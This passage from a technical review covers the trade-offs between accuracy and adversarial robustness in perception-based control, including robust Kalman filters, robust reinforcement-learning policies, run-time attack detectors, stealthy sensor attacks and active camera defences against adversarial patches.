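K is the filter's gain, which sets how much its estimate depends on the sensor, from not at all (K = 0) to entirely (K = 1). The Kalman filter uses the gain that gives the lowest average squared error for a known amount of noise.

In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied what happens when the noise changes after the designer has chosen K. For example, a perception network might learn from images taken in clear weather and then have to work in rain.

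In the simplest case, the true distance x changes as next x = ax + w, and the sensor reads x + v. The random terms w and v have variances q and r. The estimation error e then changes as

next e = (1 − K)(ae + w) − Kv

and the average squared error settles at

P = [(1 − K)²q + K²r] / [1 − a²(1 − K)²]

The sensitivity S is the amount by which P grows for each unit of extra sensor noise:

S = K² / [1 − a²(1 − K)²]

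With a = 0.9 and q = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Gain K | Error with r = 0.25 | Sensitivity | Error with r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.82 (Kalman filter for r = 0.25) | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 |

The filter with a gain of 0.5 has almost twice the Kalman filter's error when the sensor behaves as expected, but it has the lower error once r exceeds about 0.74, three times the expected value.

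Al Makdah and colleagues prove that linear filters with a constant gain cannot avoid this trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For each permitted level of ordinary error, they find the filter with the lowest sensitivity. That lowest sensitivity strictly falls as the permitted error rises from the Kalman filter's error to that of a filter that ignores its sensor. The trade-off is proved only for these best filters. A filter with a gain of 1 is both less accurate and more sensitive than one with a gain of 0.82, so a designer who starts with a gain of 1 can improve accuracy and robustness together.

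The formula for the best gains is the Kalman filter's formula with extra sensor noise added, so the designer of a robust filter is in effect planning for a noisier sensor than the one in the training data.

### Changed noise is not an attack

The theorem concerns changes in the statistics of the noise. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that their measure of sensitivity averages over all the errors the new noise might produce, whereas an attacker would pick the most harmful one.

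Even in the scalar example, lowering the gain helps much less against an attack than against random noise. Suppose an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 1 metre. The attacker does the most harm by shifting every measurement by the full metre in the same direction, which eventually moves the estimate by K/[1 − a(1 − K)]. That is 0.98 metres for the Kalman filter and 0.91 metres for the filter with a gain of 0.5. For the same loss of ordinary accuracy, the lower gain cuts the effect of extra random noise by more than half but the effect of this attack by only 7%.

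Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, study worst-case attacks on an estimator that takes a weighted sum of all the measurements in a fixed period. The attacker sees the actual measurements and the true state, then adds a perturbation whose total ℓ2 length is at most ε. The adversarially robust Kalman filter uses the weights that minimise the average squared error under this attack.

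For a single estimated quantity, the effect of the attack has a simple form. If e is the ordinary error and ‖L‖ the length of the list of weights, the attacker can raise the size of the error from |e| to |e| + ε‖L‖. The average squared error therefore rises by

2ε‖L‖ × (average of |e|) + ε²‖L‖²

An estimator with large weights is easy to attack, and some tasks require large weights. Suppose a program estimates a car's speed from the car's positions in two frames. If the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the weights are 10 and −10, and an attacker with a total budget of 0.1 metres can shift the estimated speed by 1.4 metres per second. If the frames are one second apart, the weights are 1 and −1, and the same attacker can shift the estimate by 0.14 metres per second.

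Control theorists call this a difference in observability, which is how strongly the state shows up in the measurements. They measure it with a matrix called the observability gramian. When its smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, some change in the state barely affects the measurements, so the estimator has to amplify that small effect, along with anything an attacker adds. Zhang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the extra error that an attack causes in an ordinary Kalman filter, and both bounds indicate more damage when observability is poor.

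Their simulations are consistent with this. In one, a point rotates around a centre and the sensor measures only one of its two coordinates. Slowing the rotation from about 18 degrees per step to about 8 reduced the smallest eigenvalue from 1.22 to 0.58 and worsened the trade-off between ordinary and worst-case error. In another system, a small neural network did no better than the linear estimator, and the network's true worst-case error may be higher than they measured because they only approximated the attack on it.

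Another test used a sensor whose readings drifted slowly up and down. The adversarially robust filter did much better than the Kalman filter on this sensor, but the Kalman filter did best when there was no drift. An H∞ filter, which is designed purely for the worst case, was too cautious in both tests.

### Learned estimators on a cart and pole

These results assume linear systems with known dynamics. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether similar limits apply to a two-part agent with a learned estimator. A convolutional network took images of a pole balanced on a cart and estimated the position of the pole's highest visible point. A reinforcement learning policy used the last 200 estimates to move the cart.

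Hiding the top of the pole makes the task harder for any controller, because a lower point on the pole gives less information about its tilt. Control theory sets a minimum factor by which any controller must amplify the worst kind of sensor noise. For this cart and pole, that minimum is about 2.1 with a tenth of the pole hidden and 3.9 with three tenths hidden.

The table gives the average number of steps before failure, out of a maximum of 500.

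| Share of pole hidden | Exact position | Depth camera | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 420 |
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 252 |
| 20% | 500 | 471 | 125 |
| 30% | 89 | 93 | 81 |

The typical error in estimating position was 0.03% of the position's range with the depth camera and 0.25% with the colour camera, regardless of how much of the pole was hidden. But an error of the same size did far more harm when the system was harder to observe. With a tenth of the pole hidden, the policy lasted the full 500 steps in 99% of trials with the depth camera and in 1% with the colour camera.

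The experiment suggests that learning does not remove the limits. On a system like this one, an estimator has very little accuracy to give up for robustness. The experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy an agent loses when it is made robust, because no one attacked these agents.

### What policies lose

A policy can lose ordinary performance too. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared standard training with training against the strongest attacker, which always tries to minimise the agent's reward. They used four simulated walking robots whose policies receive the state directly. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score under six kinds of attack.

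| Robot | Standard training | Strongest attacker | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker lowered the ordinary score by 32% to 72%. The Ant trained this way lost only about 4% of its score under attack, but mainly because its ordinary score was already low. An agent can therefore lose little under attack and still perform poorly.

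Li and colleagues blame the training process for the loss of ordinary accuracy. Gradient-based training improves a policy in small steps, each of which has to raise the score. A strong attacker greatly lowers the score of every fragile policy, including those that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, so training gets stuck at the mediocre one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

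Their remedy, BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation), trains against an attacker that changes the policy's action probabilities as much as it can, rather than one that minimises the reward. This attacker is often less harmful and makes it easier for training to reach better policies. Changing the attacker alone raised ordinary scores by 75% to 156% compared with training against the strongest attacker, and worst-case scores by 4% to 209%. The full method, shown in the table, also mixes in some standard training, which raised ordinary scores further but lowered worst-case scores on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

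Some of the original loss in ordinary performance was not needed for robustness. Mixing standard training into training against the strongest attacker raised the ordinary score on Hopper from 2,101 to 3,699 and the worst-case score from 1,001 to 1,130. BARPO still did clearly better under attack, with a worst-case score of 1,340.

With no attack, BARPO still scores 4% lower than standard training on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant, but no lower on the other two robots. The true losses may be larger, because standard training may not have found the best policy for ordinary conditions. It clearly had not on Hopper, where BARPO scored 20% higher with no attack.

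### Whether the two costs add up

If a robust estimator is less accurate and a robust policy earns less reward, an agent with both might lose performance from each. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses this for linear systems. For a controller that knows the exact state, the performance lost to robustness depends on controllability (how easily the actions can influence every part of the state). For an estimator, it depends on observability. In simulations of complete systems, poor controllability and poor observability compounded each other, making the trade-off more severe.

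They also found that an attacker makes the design of the estimator depend on the controller. In the ordinary version of this problem, an engineer can design the best version of each separately and then connect them. Under attack, the best estimator depends on how much its errors will later degrade control. This is a theoretical argument for training an agent's perception and control together.

A designer may not need to make both perception and control robust. Al Makdah and colleagues simulated a vehicle steered by camera measurements and looked for the best trade-off between performance under the expected noise and sensitivity to changes in that noise. They got the same trade-off curve by adjusting only the estimator, only the controller, or both. They did not prove that this holds in general, and they studied changes in noise rather than an attacker. Still, the result suggests that making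 each part as cautious as possible on its own would reduce performance unnecessarily.

Making the estimator more robust can even make the policy less conservative, because a smaller η lets a cautious car wait longer before braking. That benefit could easily outweigh a slightly larger error in normal driving.

There is little direct evidence on how much ordinary accuracy reinforcement learning agents with supervised estimators lose when they are made robust. The driving experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest, but its rewards without an attack don't show how much of any drop is due to the estimator and how much to the policy.

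### A real conflict or a failure of training

The argument that robustness conflicts with ordinary accuracy rests on proofs. The filter theorem shows this conflict for estimators, and the three-state example by Zhang and colleagues shows that a policy with a perfect ordinary score can get no reward under attack. They conclude that the usual definition of an optimal policy probably doesn't suit agents under attack.

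Li and colleagues considered such conflicts rare in their earlier work on measurement error, and their experiments gave some support for this. They trained agents on four Atari games to reduce the largest errors in their Q-values instead of the average error. The agents scored about the same with and without a ten-step attack.

Their estimate of how rare the conflicts are seems too optimistic, though. They put the share of affected states at roughly ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. That would be right if the best action changed only at isolated points. For a car, it changes along a curve of gaps and speeds, and the strip of affected states around that curve shrinks only in proportion to ε. If the attacker can shift each quantity by 1% of its range, about 2% of states are affected, not the 0.01% that their formula gives.

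The evidence on training failure is stronger. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to the BARPO study: attacks that are too strong during training can make a task effectively unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing useful, while attacks that are too weak give little robustness. Most of the score lost on the walking robots was avoidable, because a better choice of attacker recovered it.

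The two views are compatible, because the filter theorem applies only to estimators that are already optimal. A large perception network trained to minimize average error is probably more like the filter with a gain of 1, which can become both more accurate and more robust. Once better training can no longer improve both, further gains in robustness will reduce accuracy, most of all for quantities that are hard to estimate from camera images, such as the speed of a distant car.

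## Detecting and correcting false state estimates during operation

Run-time checks can catch some of the errors that remain after training, without changing either network. In a two-part agent, they can work directly on the estimated state.

### What to compare the estimate with

A detector can compare the estimate with a prediction from the laws of motion. Suppose the estimated gap to the car ahead was 30 metres a tenth of a second ago and is closing at 10 metres per second. The new gap should be 29 metres, so an estimate of 34 is 5 metres too high. Engineers call this difference the residual. If residuals in normal driving have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, this one is ten standard deviations from zero. A χ² (chi-squared) detector squares the number of standard deviations, which gives 100 here, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 3.84 would catch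 this error and give false alarms at 5% of normal steps.

Smaller errors are harder to detect. If an attacker shifts every residual by one standard deviation, the χ² detector raises an alarm at only 17% of steps. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector does better because it subtracts a small allowance from each residual and adds up the results over time. With an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five, it would typically raise an alarm after about ten steps.

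But predictions come from earlier estimates, which may also be false. If the program accepts the gap of 34 metres, it predicts 33 for the next step. An attacker who keeps adding 5 metres will produce an estimate of 33, so the residual is large once and then returns to zero. A second sensor avoids this problem. If a radar measures the true gap, its readings will differ from the camera's estimates at every step of the attack. A later camera image can also help, since a printed pattern that works from 30 metres may fail from 15.

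A designer can use such comparisons to correct the estimated state, to raise an alarm, or to make the agent gather better evidence. Filtering the image before it reaches the perception network is a fourth defence, and it requires no state estimate.

Designers can also give an end-to-end agent a readable state estimate by training a separate estimator to run beside it. Khazraei and colleagues did this in their simulations, where the policy worked directly from images and only the detector used the estimated position. But an attacker might mislead the policy while leaving the separate estimate correct, which can't happen when the policy acts on the same estimate that the detector checks.

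### Cleaning the image

Zhang and colleagues tested three simple filters on the world-model agents in ARB4WM, using eight of the benchmark's tasks. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and the third filter adds random Gaussian noise. They measured how much of the lost performance each filter restored:

recovery = (score with filter − score under attack) / (score without attack − score under attack)

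If an agent scores 900 without an attack, 300 under attack and 600 under attack with the filter, the recovery is 0.5. A negative value means the filter lowered the score under attack.

When the attacker didn't account for the filter, compression and median filtering restored the most, but neither restored everything. Both remove fine pixel patterns and keep the larger shapes the agent needs. Adding random noise did worse because it doesn't target the perturbation and can hide useful pixels.

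The filters helped less against an adaptive attack, which accounts for the filter when computing the perturbation. Compression and median filtering lost the most effectiveness, probably because they always produce the same output for a given image, so an attacker can plan for it. Random noise lost less, but its recovery was already weak and sometimes negative.

The benefit also depended on the task. Recovery was highest when a robot arm had to slide a plate and lowest when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the plate, table and goal remain recognisable in a smoothed image, while the thin pole blurs. Balancing also leaves little room for delay or error. The agents work from images of only 64 by 64 pixels, so filtering can remove small details. For example, a 3 by 3 median filter erases a vertical line one pixel wide, because the line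 fills at most three of the nine pixels in any window.

The agents had trained on unfiltered images, so training them with the filter in place might reduce this loss. The recovery score can also exaggerate a filter's harm when the attack is weak. If an attack lowers a score from 900 to 890 and the filter lowers it to 870, the recovery is −2, even though the agent has lost only 3% of its original score. One such case can cancel several real improvements when recovery scores are averaged.

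A world-model agent can also check an image against its own prediction of what should come next. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, which deals with noise and faulty sensors, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) reject bad inputs using the model's surprise, a measure of how badly an input fits the model's predictions. They report more stable behaviour from two quite different world models, DreamerV3 and Cosmos. Their method covers agents with one or several faulty sensors.

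An attacker would be harder to deal with than a faulty sensor. The ARB4WM attack that widens the gap between prediction and observation should be the easiest to notice in this way, but it was rarely the most damaging. An attacker could also look for perturbations that do harm without causing much surprise. Nor can an agent reject images for long. In the earlier lane example, a car 10 centimetres from the centre would be 62 centimetres away after ten steps without a usable image.

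All these filters work best if an attack leaves something unnatural in the image. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes perturbations that are made with an image generator and not confined to a small ε-ball, and reports that they weakened existing defences. A filter that removes faint noise cannot correct an altered image that looks like an ordinary picture of a different scene, because the image contains no such noise.

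### Cleaning the estimated state

A program can also correct ŝ before passing it to the policy, most obviously by limiting how far the estimate can be from its predicted value. With a limit of 1.5 metres, the estimate of 34 metres in the earlier example becomes 30.5. This prevents sudden jumps, but if each corrected estimate is the basis for the next prediction, an error can still grow by 1.5 metres per step and reach 15 metres after ten steps.

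Rounding the estimates is another option, but it's less useful than it looks. If an attacker can shift the estimated gap by half a metre, a car that should brake below 20 metres may not brake until the true gap is 19.5 metres. If a program rounds each estimate to the nearest multiple of 2 metres, anything from 19 to 21 becomes 20. The car then brakes at 19 metres without an attack and at 18.5 with one, so the attack still delays braking by half a metre.

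Rounding helps if the policy has accidental weaknesses. In the earlier example, the policy chose wrongly in a narrow strip in the middle of every metre of road, so rounding the position to whole metres would keep it from ever receiving a position inside a strip. Real weaknesses won't all fall between the rounded values, but the designer can at least test the policy at every rounded value if there are few enough of them. This is easy for one quantity with 100 values, but six such quantities have a trillion combinations.

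### Attacks that no alarm can detect

An alarm is useful if it triggers a safer action, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor. But a detector that runs 100 times a second with a 5% false alarm rate gives about five false alarms per second, so the car can't do anything drastic at every alarm. It would have to respond only when alarms are unusually frequent.

*AD²* tested its detector against an attacker who wasn't trying to avoid it. Khazraei and colleagues asked whether an attacker who is trying to avoid detection could escape every possible detector.

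Their definition of stealth compares a detector with random guessing. A program that ignores its data and raises an alarm 5% of the time has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 5%. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector's detection rate is higher than its false alarm rate. It is stealthy to within a margin m if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than m. With m = 0.1, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches the attack at most 15% of the time. The detector may use all the readings up to any moment, so the limit still holds if it waits longer.

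What matters is how different the readings under attack are from normal ones, statistically. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures this, and it is zero when the two have the same distribution. An attack is strictly stealthy exactly when D = 0, and it is stealthy to within m if

D ≤ ln(1/(1 − m²))

For m = 0.1, the limit on D is about 0.01.

Khazraei and colleagues prove that stealthy attacks can drive a system far from its target if two main conditions hold. The plant (the physical system under control) must be unstable by itself, so that small deviations grow unless corrected. With the controller working normally, the system must also return quickly to its target. Nonlinear systems must also meet limits on how sharply the plant's and controller's responses vary, and these limits are easier to meet when the system returns to its target faster.

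An upright pendulum is unstable in this sense. A car has a milder version of the problem. If its heading is off by one degree at 25 metres per second, it moves 44 centimetres sideways every second until the heading is corrected.

A good controller helps an attacker because it responds to false readings as if they were genuine and quickly steers the apparent state back to its target. The readings soon look normal again, but the true state doesn't get the corrections it needs and, because the plant is unstable, moves further and further from the target.

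Suppose the readings under attack start out slightly different from normal, and one controller halves the difference at each step while another reduces it by only 10%. With Gaussian noise, the bound on D grows with the sum of the squared differences, which is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33 for the fast controller and 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26 for the slow one. If D is 0.01 with the fast controller, it is about 0.04 with the slow one, and m rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. A detector with 5% false alarms might then catch at most 25% of attacks instead of at most 15%. Because a slow controller also lets ordinary errors accumulate, better detection is a poor reason to choose one.

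For a linear plant with separate perception and control, accurate perception also gives an attacker a stronger guarantee of stealth, because the bound on D grows with the perception network's ordinary error. Making the estimator less accurate would weaken this guarantee, but it would again harm normal control.

### What a stealthy attacker needs

These attackers are much more powerful than attackers limited to small perturbations. They must know how the plant moves and be able to replace the camera images with convincing images of a false state. Khazraei and colleagues expect that replacing the images would require breaking into the camera's software or its connection to the controller, because physical interference with the sensor may not give enough control. The attackers don't need to know the perception network's parameters or the noise statistics.

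For a nonlinear plant, stealth also depends on how well the attacker can track the true state during the attack. With a perfect running estimate, the attacker can come as close to strict stealth as they like. Otherwise, the guarantee of stealth weakens the farther they want to push the system. For a linear plant, the attacker doesn't need a running estimate.

To avoid detection, an attacker who falsifies the camera images must also falsify any other sensor that would reveal the true state. For example, a detector can identify the attack if the images show a car in the centre of its lane while an untouched sensor measures it drifting. An independent sensor on a separate, authenticated connection is therefore one of the better defences, because the proof that an attack can go undetected assumes the attacker can falsify every such sensor.

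In both simulations, the attacker had access to the sensors other than the camera. In one, a policy trained by reinforcement learning balanced an inverted pendulum using camera images and measurements of its angular velocity. In the other, a similar policy kept a car in its lane at 25 metres per second using images and measurements of its heading. The attacks drove the pendulum into an unsafe region and the car to the side of the road. Across 1,000 runs with the car, χ² and CUSUM detectors raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it.

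The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be unsafe. Khazraei and colleagues expect that a plant which is stable without control would be protected, but leave the formal analysis to later work. "Any detector" means any detector that works from the estimated state and the other sensor readings, not one that examines the image itself. A forged image may contain editing errors or an out-of-date background that are lost when the perception network reduces the image to a few numbers. A designer who relies only on the readable interface for detection therefore can't use that evidence.

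### Moving the camera to get a better view

An agent that can move its camera can look again from another viewpoint. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* presents REIN-EAD, which does this to recognise faces, household objects and vehicles that carry adversarial patches. Its only actions are camera movements and its only task is recognition, so it isn't a control agent in the usual sense.

REIN-EAD has a perception network with memory, which combines each new view with what it has retained from earlier ones, and a policy that chooses the next movement. Training has two stages. The perception network first learns from views taken with random camera movements, because an untrained network would give the policy misleading feedback. The two then train together. The perception network keeps its supervised loss, with an added penalty for uncertain predictions, and the policy learns by reinforcement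 learning from the reward

r_t = (previous loss) − γ × (new loss)

where the loss measures how wrong the recognition is. Suppose the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and then to 0.5, with γ = 0.95. The rewards are 2.0 − 1.14 = 0.86 and 1.2 − 0.475 = 0.725. Discounted and added together, they come to 1.55, which equals 2.0 − 0.95² × 0.5. The intermediate loss cancels out, so the policy can afford a view that is unhelpful in itself if it leads to a better one.

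The training patches were computed once, in advance, against a frozen image-recognition network. Without the supervised loss in the joint stage, the error rose quickly, fluctuated and never settled. The driving experiment by Wu and colleagues also supported keeping a supervised loss on the estimator.

REIN-EAD performed very well against ordinary patch attacks. On household objects, white-box attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time without a defence and 3% to 4% with REIN-EAD. In the driving simulator CARLA, patches on the sides of vehicles cut an undefended detector's average precision from 81% to between 28% and 39%, while with REIN-EAD it stayed at 82% or above. The same 41 vehicle models appeared in training and testing, though in different places. Accuracy on unaltered objects was slightly higher with REIN-EAD than without it in all three kinds of task, presumably because extra views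 help there too.

The face-recognition tests show where the protection came from. The table gives the success rate of patches meant to make one person look like another.

| System | Basic patch | Patch designed for many viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One view, no defence | 100% | 98% |
| Random movement, without memory | 4% | 77% |
| Perception network with memory, without learned movement | 18% | 31% |
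| EAD, an earlier version with learned movement | 3% | 11% |
| REIN-EAD | 2% | 7% |

Random movement alone defeated most of the basic patches but did little against patches designed to work from many angles. Memory and learned movement both helped substantially against those.

### Adaptive attacks on the moving camera

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* also tests attacks designed with the defence in mind. Some target only the perception network's memory, and others are meant to stop the policy from moving the camera. An attack on the whole pipeline has to compute gradients through every view and movement, which takes a lot of memory. This was feasible for EAD, which takes 4 views, but not for REIN-EAD, which takes 16. The paper also tests an approximation that averages over random camera movements. It reports success rates for impersonating someone else and for avoiding recognition.

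| Target of the attack | EAD | REIN-EAD |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation with random movements | 8.3% / 22.1% | 4.2% / 8.2% |
| Perception only | 1.0% / 10.1% | 2.1% / 3.1% |
| Movement policy only | 9.4% / 16.8% | 2.2% / 2.1% |
| Whole pipeline | 7.3% / 15.8% | not tested |

The adaptive attacks on REIN-EAD in the table were weaker than an ordinary attack. The patch designed for many viewpoints, which took no account of the defence, succeeded 7.4% and 13.5% of the time. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. The adaptive attacks in the table therefore probably fell well short of the worst case. On household objects, the approximate adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time against REIN-EAD, which was lower than the 45% for the next best defence but about seven times the rate for ordinary attacks.

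Some failures did not depend on the attacker's knowledge of the defence. REIN-EAD kept classifying a green doll as broccoli because a patch covered the doll's face, its most distinctive part. REIN-EAD also remained uncertain about a partly eaten apple with a patch on it.

Moving the camera defends against a patch because the patch is fixed in the scene, but it does not help against an attacker who controls the camera's output and can falsify each new view as it arrives.

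It would also be harder to use on the road. In the vehicle tests, the camera could swing up to 60 degrees to either side of its target, which a car in traffic can't do. The face-recognition system takes about 11.5 milliseconds to process each view. At that rate, 16 views take 184 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 4.6 metres. Moving between views would take more time.

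A driving agent could use a milder version and slow down when its estimates of an object disagree, which would give it more views before it has to decide. In the earlier example of an attack that hides a sign on 90% of independent looks, going from 10 looks to 20 cuts the chance that the sign is hidden on every look from 35% to 12%. Successive views of the same patch are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller.
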